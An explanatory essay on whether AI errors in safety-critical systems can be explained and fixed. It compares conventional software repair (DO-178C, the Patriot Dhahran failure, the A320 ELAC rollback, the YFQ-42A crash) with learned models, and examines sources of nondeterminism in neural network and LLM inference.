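# Explainability and determinism as requirements for fixing AI errors in safety-critical systems

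## What is being demanded when an AI system makes a dangerous error?

A safety-critical system, such as a flight control system, an air-defence radar or a driverless car, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy what it is meant to protect. Engineers have traditionally written the software for these systems line by line, and when a system went wrong, its makers had to explain why and show that their correction would work. Many newer systems contain learned models, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers, regulators and armed forces now disagree about whether makers can do the same for these models, and whether they should have to.

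The dispute is about explainability and determinism. Explainability means that someone can say why the system produced a particular output. Determinism loosely means that a system behaves the same way every time. People use the word for repeatability (the same input and internal state always give the same output), bounded timing (the answer always arrives within a known time) and guaranteed behaviour (a stated property holds for every input in a stated set).

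### Five steps after a failure

Suppose an air-defence system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile. The engineer who has to put this right has five jobs.

1. Reproduce the failure. A failure is the wrong behaviour itself, here the label "hostile". The engineer feeds the recorded radar data back in and checks that the same label comes out.
2. Find its cause. The defect inside the system that produces a failure is called a fault.
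3. Change the system. Any change that aims to stop a known failure from happening again is a fix.
4. Show that the failure cannot recur, either on that flight's data or on other data of the same kind.
5. Show that nothing else broke. A regression is a failure that the change introduces in a case the system handled correctly before, such as a hostile aircraft that now passes as friendly.

To reproduce a failure reliably, an engineer needs the system to give the same output each time it runs on the same data. If the recorded data gives "hostile" on one run and "friendly" on the next, the engineer has nothing stable to investigate, and a clean run after the fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Finding the cause also requires an explanation of that specific failure. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which covers software-controlled machines, points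 out that statistical models of what tends to cause failures are built for prediction and are not suited to explaining one specific, possibly rare, event. The paper adds that explanations matter more as training improves, because the remaining failures are rarer and less expected.

Engineers can change a learned model without explaining its error, by retraining it on more data, but then only test results give them reason to think they have fixed the fault. To show that the failure cannot recur, they need guaranteed behaviour. Repeatability ensures only that the recorded input will produce the same output again, and no later flight will produce exactly that input. When engineers search for regressions, repeatability ensures that any difference in behaviour between the old and new versions comes from the change, and explanation suggests where to look.

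Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells failure analysis, recommends a similar sequence for AI in robots, aircraft and medical devices. After finding the root cause, a company can retrain the model, validate the fix in simulation and on real hardware, test nearby edge cases and monitor for recurrence. Exponent's stated aim is to reduce the likelihood of recurrence, which is more modest than the fourth step above.

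In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), Christian Debes of the vendor SPRYFOX says that a responsible team stops, asks whether the problem arose in training or in use, and tries similar inputs to see whether the failure is systematic. He says most teams just log the error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on. This is one practitioner's impression, not a survey finding, and he is talking about machine learning in general, where pressure to ship is high and the stakes are often low.

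### Why a learned model has no faulty line

Programmers write the logic of conventional software themselves. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aviation developers must also trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test that it satisfies each one. If the software identified the friendly aircraft as hostile because someone typed "less than" instead of "greater than", an engineer could find the line, correct it and say which requirement it violated.

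*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes how engineers build a learned model. An engineer picks a general-purpose mathematical function, *f*, that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. For an image, *x* might be the list of all pixel values and *y* a 1 or a 0 for whether some object is present. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are called weights in a neural network. A training algorithm runs the function on examples with known answers, measures how far the predictions are from those answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating this until the fit is good enough. Engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples held back from training. In almost all deployed systems, they also freeze the weights before release, so the model stops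 learning once it is in use.

The paper illustrates this with a toy case in which eleven training points are taken from the curve *y* = *x*², with small measurement errors. A program that contains the equation gets every value right, while a model that has only the points follows the curve closely where they are dense and drifts away from it where two neighbouring points are far apart. The model still returns a number in that gap, with no indication that it is a guess.

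Nobody can point to the line of code behind a neural network's bad decision, because the same lines run whether the answer is right or wrong. The code mostly multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions to the next layer. It contains no rules about aircraft, because everything specific to the task is in the weights, which number in the billions in the largest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the company's developers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that no human can easily decipher the result.

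The contrast is one of degree, though. David Sadek, a research executive at the French aerospace and defence company Thales, says in the company's *The artificial intelligence on which the critical systems that we develop* that people can also write rules so tangled that it becomes almost impossible to trace how inputs turn into outputs.

Training also changes what an error is. Stadelmann and colleagues hold that a model which outputs the most plausible answer, given its training data, will sometimes be wrong as a matter of course; freedom from error is not part of the method. They give the example of a visual inspection system that is right on 95% of images. If inspecting one large item takes 30 images, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. (The sum assumes that the errors are independent. Real errors often cluster, which would lower the figure.)

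It is unclear what "fault" means in a learned model. Sadek recalls a system that learned to recognise lions in the savannah and then labelled a cow as a lion because it had picked up on the savannah. He gives no source for the story, but it illustrates the difficulty. The code ran correctly and the weights were the ones that training produced. Engineers might disagree about whether the fault lay in the weights or in a set of photographs with too few cows. *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* (Camacho, 2026), written for the testing-software vendor Parasoft, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for cases like this, in which a system behaves unsafely although no component has failed.

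Sometimes the defect is in the instructions given to the system. *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021) describes a satellite controller whose objective is to collect as many images as possible. The controller works as specified, but it neglects targets far from where the satellite is already pointing because the objective omits each image's priority.

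### Who makes the demand

The idea that a maker must remove the cause of a defect is older than learned models, and in aviation it is law. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires aircraft manufacturers to have corrective action procedures that "eliminate the causes" of any departure from the approved design, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) keeps the same wording. But the rule is about products that differ from their approved design, or lapses in the quality system. It is a precedent for demanding that makers remove the cause of a learned model's error, but does not itself require this when the model is installed exactly as approved.

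Thales often states the demand, and it also sells a proposed solution. Its chief scientist, Marko Erman, told reporters in Singapore that trust in critical systems has to be proved. According to Computer Weekly's *Thales: Trust in AI for critical systems needs to be engineered*, he gave the example of a system with one millisecond to tell friend from foe. He argued that models that rely on data alone pick up correlations and miss causes. Shark bites and ice-cream sales, for example, rise together because both follow warm weather. Thales's solution is "hybrid AI", which combines learning with physics, logic and operational rules, and which the company says allows it to prove reliability scientifically. The figures given at the briefing were for performance gains, with a radar classifier identifying drones 35% better and cutting false alarms by 70%, but an engineer cannot use them to work out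 how to correct the false alarms that remain.

Sadek's colleague Juliette Mattioli addresses repair more directly. In Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, she says that three people must be able to understand a system's behaviour: its user, the designer who debugs it and the auditor who certifies it. They need different explanations. In Sadek's example, a digital co-pilot tells a pilot to turn 45 degrees. The pilot wants to know that there is a storm ahead, not that the third layer of a network was 30% active. The designer may well need the detail about the network instead.

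Much of the case for explainability shifts between these audiences. Slingerland and Perry, of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems, report that engineers must demonstrate that an algorithm will accomplish its task "as well as how", which seems to be the designer's need. But they define interpretability as how well a user can understand and agree with the reasons given for an output, and their example is an operator who sees why the system has called an object a foe and so feels confident enough to engage it. An explanation can fully meet the operator's need without showing the engineer anything to change.

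*Explainable AI* (2026) uses an analogy with structural inspection to tell certifiers that an explanation would show why a model behaves as it does, while accuracy figures show only how well it did on past tests. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is aimed at engineers, calls explainability even more vital after a failure. It notes that the opaque component often comes from a third party, so the investigating team may have no access to its internals. Its method therefore works from outcomes and doesn't require that access.

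The fullest statement of what repair would require comes from the computer scientist Neel Somani. He writes about large language models, but takes the patching of safety-critical software as his comparison. Somani, in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, addresses the researchers who try to work out which internal parts of a network do what, and proposes that they aim for "debuggability". This has three stages:

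- Localise. Engineers identify the mechanism responsible for a behaviour. The test is whether, within a defined set of inputs, the behaviour can ever occur while the mechanism is inactive, or the mechanism be active without the behaviour.
- Intervene. They alter that mechanism so that the behaviour disappears on those inputs and nothing else on them gets worse.
- Certify. They prove claims about every input in the set, by mathematical methods and not by sampling.

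These match steps two to five of the engineer's task; Somani does not discuss reproducing the failure. He does not expect to find a single true cause for each output, since networks contain redundant and overlapping pathways, and he thinks a proof that a large model will never produce harmful output is out of reach. He observes that engineers can prove a given patch to a web browser closes a given hole without new regressions, even though nobody can prove the browser will never crash. For learned models, such proofs are still a research programme. He points to early results on small circuits and verification-friendly components, but the integration and scaling that he says remain are a large part of the work.

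### The argument in premises

Put together, these demands rest on an argument that its proponents seldom write out in full:

1. Dangerous failures in a safety-critical system are intolerable, so one that has happened must not happen again.
2. Only removing its cause ensures that.
3. Nobody can remove a cause without knowing what it is.
4. The correction must hold every time.

If the first three are true, makers need explanations. Add the fourth and they need determinism as well. Each of the four is contested.

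Most people would agree that a maker should act after a dangerous failure, but existing practice permits some failures. Sadek puts the maximum rate of hazardous failures in avionics at one per million flight hours and says Thales aims for one per trillion. Someone who accepts such a limit can accept that a failure may recur, provided it is rare enough. Slingerland and Perry observe that AI systems may face a higher standard than human decision-makers, but whether they should is a separate question.

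Engineers commonly leave a fault in place and block its effects, which counts against the claim that only removing the cause will do. Slingerland and Perry include a deterministic backup controller among their own recommendations, and describe a rule-based system that halts a spacecraft's automated manoeuvres when another craft is near. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby also seek assurance from safeguards around the model. Stadelmann and colleagues want a human who can check each result independently, though it is hard to see how anyone could do that in Erman's one millisecond.

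There is some evidence from practice on whether a repair requires knowing the cause, but it is thin. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers who maintain neural networks. One had a model that was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnicity. The researcher found more data with many such names and retrained the model. The researcher knew which inputs went wrong and suspected the data, but apparently never looked for a mechanism in the weights. The two sides disagree largely about whether that counts as knowing the cause. Zohra and Johnson also describe a hypothetical engineer, Alex, whose tools report drifting data and unstable internal values but not their causes. Alex then spends weeks on retraining and adjustments. Neither example involves a safety-critical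 system.

"Every time" is the least clear phrase in the argument. It may mean that the system now gives the right answer whenever the recorded input is run again. Camacho says deep-learning models cannot do even that, but his examples, changes in lighting and sensor noise, alter the input, so the claim is open to dispute. The phrase may instead mean that the system gives the right answer for every input of the relevant kind. According to *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, it is often impossible to guarantee behaviour fully before deployment because the surroundings vary so much, while Somani thinks guarantees are achievable if engineers first set bounds on the inputs. The Aerospace Corporation seems to have met the same ambiguity. For their May 2021 revision, Slingerland and Perry replaced "reproducibility" in their list of attributes with "stability",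 which they define as consistent predictions across a routine range of inputs.

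## How are errors found and fixed in conventional safety-critical software?

Engineers call software faults systematic, meaning that the same conditions trigger the same failure each time, in every copy of the program. Metal parts, by contrast, can fail through wear, and identical parts fail at different times. Suppose an airliner should sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up, but a programmer has typed 50 by mistake. The warning will come too late on every such approach, in every aircraft that runs the program. Once someone corrects the number, that mistake cannot cause another late warning.

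This is why people expect a software fix to hold every time. But a backup computer running the same program does not protect against a systematic fault, because it will make the same mistake at the same moment. Such a fault can also go unnoticed for years if testing never produces the conditions that trigger it.

Those conditions can include the input, what is in the computer's memory, how long the computer has been switched on and the exact order in which its tasks ran. If an engineer does not know which of these mattered, a systematic fault can look random.

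### How DO-178C supports a fix

Developers of airborne software normally follow the standard DO-178C to obtain certification, an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets its safety requirements. The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011. Developers assign software to one of five levels based on how much harm its failure could do. They have to meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at level D, where the consequences would be minor.

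Many of these objectives concern traceability. Developers break each requirement into more detailed ones before writing the code. They also record the links between requirements, code and tests, so that an engineer can start from any of these and find the others.

In the landing-gear example, an engineer can follow the links from the requirement for a warning to the code that implements it. If the requirement specifies 500 feet and the code uses 50, the code is wrong, and so are the tests that should have caught the error. If the two agree, the requirement may be at fault. For example, it may not specify what should happen when the altimeter sends no reading. The engineer then has to correct the requirement before reworking the code and tests that depend on it.

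Before making a change, engineers analyse what else it could affect. Other functions may use the same altitude value, or the new code may take longer to run and delay another task. They use the recorded links to help decide which tests to repeat. They then run those tests on the new version, usually with a broader set to look for regressions, and record exactly which version passed.

They also check how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The landing-gear warning depends on two conditions, being below 500 feet and having the gear up, so three tests are enough:

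- Below 500 feet with the gear up, the warning sounds.
- Above 500 feet with the gear up, it stays silent.
- Below 500 feet with the gear down, it stays silent.

If some of the code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

None of this proves that the software is free of faults. Developers test against the requirements, so the tests may also miss situations that the requirements omit. Reaching level A does not entitle developers to claim a particular failure rate either. The case for trusting the software is that careful, documented work makes dangerous faults unlikely, and the documents help engineers find those that remain. For neural networks, aviation authorities are having to work out what could replace the links between requirements and code.

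### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, traced the failure to a small error in how the system's computer handled time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) and a short article by the computer scientist Robert Skeel together explain the failure in unusual detail.

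When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from the range gate, an area around that point. If the Scud was outside the gate, the system lost it.

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million.

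Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours of continuous operation | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
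| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column is based on an assumed target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the Patriot was expected to lose its target after running for about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100.

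But Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since someone switched it on. If both times are 0.34 seconds too low, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other.

He found that an earlier correction had upset this balance. When the Army adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. After 100 hours, it could calculate a gap of 1.34 seconds between two pulses that were one second apart, and look for the Scud much too far along its path.

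On Skeel's account, the failure was a regression, because the old, uniformly inaccurate code would have tracked the missile better than the partly corrected code did. Skeel gives no source for this discovery beyond "further inquiries", and GAO does not mention it, although its investigators examined the relevant programs. But his account explains why the error did not cancel out, which GAO's does not. Analysing the effects of a change should catch this kind of mistake. An engineer who had listed every place where the program converted clock time would have seen that some still used the old method.

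Finding the problem depended on recorded data. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided not to attach external ones because they feared this would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Army released corrected software five days later, but it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

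The explanation could have saved lives even before the new software arrived. The error grows in proportion to running time, so the 20% shift after eight hours in the Israeli data implied a 50% shift after 20 hours, when officials said the Patriot would no longer track a Scud. Army officials could have calculated this limit without running a battery for 20 hours, but they did not. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so doing it every few hours would have kept the error small. On 21 February the officials warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target.

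The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The loss of precision was tolerable under those assumptions.

### The crash of a drone with a new autopilot

Outsiders know much less about the crash of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. It crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman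 flights after mishap*.

The company's president, David Alexander, said in an interview for Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) that the company had designed a new autopilot for the hard manoeuvres of a fighter, using a method called non-linear inversion. An autopilot of this type usually contains a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds to its controls, and works backwards from the required motion to the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance for the aircraft, the control movements will be wrong too.

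The crash is poor evidence for either side of the argument about AI, because the public accounts do not say whether the autopilot contained a learned model. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes the autopilot from the "AI pilot", separate software that chooses manoeuvres from a human operator's directions. But the autopilot could still have contained a learned model, since engineers can write a flight controller entirely as equations or add a learned model to adjust it.

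Outsiders also can't easily judge the fix. "Miscalculation" could mean a wrong formula, a wrong value for the fuel on board or a combination of conditions that nobody had tested, and each would need a different correction. Alexander said the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, while the company's standard one had made nearly 700,000. Even if all 43 had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 7% per flight (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The reviewers must have relied largely on their understanding of the cause and on tests that the company has not described.

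### The Airbus A320's return to older software

Airbus made a fix in late 2025 before investigators had established the cause of the failure. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from the pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to US accident investigators (NTSB Reports, *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB*, 2025). French investigators say the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it (BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*). They think it probably happened as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help to move its control surfaces.

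Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in ELACs running software version L104. A particle that strikes a computer chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which is called a bit flip. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) to go back to an earlier version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next flight. It said that earlier versions for the same hardware did not have the weakness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change compulsory the same day in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), warning that in the worst case an elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure could withstand.

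Some aircraft needed only a software upload, while others needed replacement units. Airbus estimated that the work would take three hours of labour. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed it.

Returning to an earlier version is an attractive fix because engineers only need to know that the new version has a weakness and the old one does not. The old version has also been certified and flown for years, so the risk of an unfamiliar regression is low. But airlines lose the improvements the new version was meant to provide. Airbus had introduced L104 as part of a programme named "Safety Beyond Standard", so a change apparently meant to make the aircraft safer may have made it vulnerable.

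Investigators have not confirmed what happened on the JetBlue flight. The US account of the ongoing investigation calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor". Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a BBC report in which Airbus said it had tested several scenarios and ruled out everything except a bit flip. A bit flip leaves no physical trace, so Airbus inferred it by eliminating the alternatives.

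An article in The SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, suggests, as a guess, that L104 contained new functions whose results the other computers did not cross-check.

A bit flip is a random event, so replaying the flight's data through a healthy computer would not reproduce the failure. But the software's lack of protection against bit flips is systematic, because every computer with L104 has the same weakness. Airbus cannot stop radiation from reaching an aircraft, but it told the BBC that its software update rapidly refreshes a corrupted value before it can affect the flight controls.

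In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. EASA still bars L104 from the affected aircraft, but allows L103+ and later ELAC versions that Airbus has approved.

### How often fixes go wrong

Faulty fixes, like the partial correction of the Patriot code, also occur in other software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan et al., 2011) examined post-release fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. It found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were themselves incorrect and affected users.

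*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower figure from the software consultant Capers Jones, who puts the share of repairs that introduce a new defect at roughly 7%, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an incorrect fix may fail to solve the original problem without creating a new one.

Fixing one regression can also introduce another, as in the cases Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*.

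These are not failure rates for aircraft software. The developers of general-purpose operating systems do not have to follow anything like DO-178C, and independent reviews and repeated tests should catch some of the mistakes that they miss. But the studies do show that being able to read the code does not ensure a correct repair. Yin and colleagues say that the people who wrote and reviewed the bad fixes usually did not know enough about the code involved. In 27% of cases, the developer had never worked on the relevant files before. (On its own, that number does not show that unfamiliarity causes mistakes, because newcomers may make many of the good fixes too.)

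Developers had the most trouble with concurrency bugs, which arise when tasks running at the same time interfere with one another. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of fixes for these bugs were incorrect. For example, two tasks might share a count of nearby aircraft, which stands at five, and each detect a different new aircraft. If both tasks read the five before either updates the count, both write six, when the answer should be seven. On most runs, one task finishes before the other starts and the count is right.

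An engineer who replays the same radar data may never see this failure, because the data does not determine exactly when each task runs. Adding code to record the program's activity can slow one task by a few millionths of a second, which may be enough to make the bug disappear. Programmers call such bugs "Heisenbugs", after Werner Heisenberg, the physicist associated with the idea that observing something disturbs it.

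A Heisenbug also makes it hard to show that a fix worked. If a failure occurs once in every 1,000 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 runs will be clean even if the bug is still there. An explanation of the bug can be better evidence than testing. An engineer who finds that two tasks can update the count at the same time can make the second wait for the first, and then reason that no order of events will leave an aircraft out of the count. Designers of flight software value determinism partly because it avoids this problem, and they often achieve it by giving each task a fixed time slot.

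### What standard this sets for AI

Requiring a complete explanation for an AI error and a correction that can never fail sets a higher standard than makers of conventional software reliably meet. Airlines fly A320s with software that Airbus changed based on a probable cause. DO-178C does not require proof that a program has no remaining faults.

After a dangerous failure, the established standard requires makers to narrow down where the problem lies, make a change whose effects they can trace, and give an independent authority evidence that the change works. It is important that other people can check this evidence. For the Patriot correction, GAO's staff checked the Army's work themselves by studying the programs and selected machine instructions, then repeating the key calculations for longer running times.

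Makers of learned models can already meet some of this standard. They can keep old versions of a model and go back to one after a bad update, as Airbus did, and they don't need to understand what any individual weight does. This helps only if the earlier version handles the dangerous case correctly. If no version does, they have to train a new one, and an outside engineer can't tell from the list of changed weights which other decisions have changed.

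## Is a learned model deterministic?

A neural network with frozen weights is a mathematical function, so each input has exactly one output. Camacho's common claim that deep-learning models do not give the same output for the same input is therefore wrong about the model itself. When repeated runs give different results, the variation comes from how software picks among the network's outputs or how the computer does the arithmetic. Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so usually makes answers slower.

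A learned model can be repeatable. Whether its running time is bounded depends mainly on the hardware that runs it. Repeatability does not guarantee correct behaviour, because a function can return the same wrong answer every time.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has described learned models as both deterministic and non-deterministic. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which it classes as fixed and deterministic, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. Slides from the FAA (2024) repeat that learned AI creates deterministic algorithms. But the roadmap also refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", and the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* calls the algorithms "evolving" and "non-deterministic". A model that keeps learning may well give a different output for the same input as its weights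 change, but this need not involve chance, and engineers can reproduce the earlier output if they saved the earlier weights.

### Randomness in training and in picking an answer

Suppose a network has two weights, 2 and −1, multiplies them by two inputs, 3 and 4, and adds the results. The output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 every time. A large network does the same kind of arithmetic billions of times.

Training involves chance. Engineers usually start with random weights and present the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different functions. Once its weights are frozen, each function gives the same output for the same input. But an engineer who retrains a model to correct an error may find that some decisions changed only because the new run started from different random weights.

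Chance can also enter after the network has computed its output. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. A classifier that labels radar tracks normally has no such random step, because its software takes the label with the highest score.

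Computers generate these "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of choices. Recording the seed should make even a random answer repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the seed controls only how the model picks from the probabilities, which can themselves differ slightly from run to run because of rounding.

### Rounding and the order of addition

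Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Ordinary double precision keeps about 16. Near 10²⁰, the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves it unchanged. The order of a sum can therefore alter its result:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

If an air-defence network added these three numbers to get its "hostile" score, and "friendly" scored 0.05, the label would depend on which two numbers the computer added first. Numbers inside a real network are much closer in size, so the order usually affects only the last few digits, and the label changes only if two scores are nearly tied. Such a change is more likely at low precision, and many networks run on 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism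 in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which reduces the discrepancies.

Rounding is deterministic. The Patriot's clock, for example, lost the same amount at every tick. Rounding makes two runs give different results only if something changes the order of the additions.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, do thousands of calculations at once. If a GPU adds up the partial results in whatever order they finish, the total can vary. The routines that produce a language model's output generally add in a fixed order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that finishing order is mostly not why the outputs of language models in use vary, though many people blame it. The company's researchers ran the same matrix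 multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit. Finishing order can still matter during training, where one common routine depends on it. A widely used version of that routine avoids the problem but takes 40% more computation.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a language model's answers to batching. A company that runs a model for many customers processes their requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the service is. The GPU software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. If a request arrives alone, the software may split the sum *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* between two processors and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In a larger batch, one processor may add all four numbers from left to right. A customer who sends the same question twice can therefore get two different answers if the number of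 requests from other customers changes.

An aircraft's computer does not process requests from other users. If it always handles one camera image at a time, with the same software on the same hardware, this source of variation disappears.

### 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

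The researchers then replaced the GPU routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The repeatable version, which the researchers had made little effort to optimise, took 55 seconds, or 42 after they improved one routine.

A test of one prompt on one model cannot show how often answers diverge in general. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests on a different model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two answers to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. But once one token differed, the rest of the text soon differed too, because a language model uses each token it has produced as input for the next.

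They also found that repeatability can slow a service for everyone using it. With 11 requests running together, the system produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative generates text with the fast routines, then checks it in blocks of fixed size and redoes any part that fails.

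In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) measured an even larger slowdown. One step of text generation for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds with the order-preserving routines. They reduced the slower time to 32.6 milliseconds by filling every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the fast routines always divide the work in the same way. This wastes a lot of computation when few requests are running.

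Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer. The Feynman answers would all have passed a test that short. But the researchers also found that the probabilities behind each token matched exactly, which is much stronger evidence than matching words. They promise the same output only on the same hardware and software versions, so an investigator who replays a failure on a newer chip might not see it.

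*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability for large models a "tractable engineering problem". The measurements support this, but the cost may deter companies that serve many customers at once.

### Could engineers accept some randomness?

Since making a model repeatable slows it down, engineers might prefer to allow some randomness and measure the error rate statistically. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a particular input in 10% of runs. After a fix, the engineer runs that input 300 times with different seeds and sees no errors. The engineer can then say with 95% confidence that the true error rate for that input is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million runs without an error.

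A repeatable model needs only one run per input, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems because engineers must still test a sample of inputs to estimate how the model will perform on new ones. If a model's output varies with the random seed, using a new input and a new seed for each test accounts for both sources of variation at once.

This works only if the randomness in the tests resembles the randomness in service. Engineers can arrange that with seeds, but it is much harder with batching, because the variation depends on how busy the service is at the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats such variation as a shift in the token probabilities, which can also affect randomly sampled answers.

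Engineers can also keep randomness and still reproduce a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues attach a separate sequence of random numbers to each request, so a random answer comes out the same when someone runs it again. Some researchers object to determinism on principle, and the subtitle of *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) includes the words "Deterministic Inference Kills". Their objection concerns language models, where variety can be useful. It is less clear how an air-defence operator would benefit from getting different labels for the same input.

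### Does the answer arrive in time?

A repeatable answer is no use to a pilot if it comes too late, so engineers of flight systems need to know a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run.

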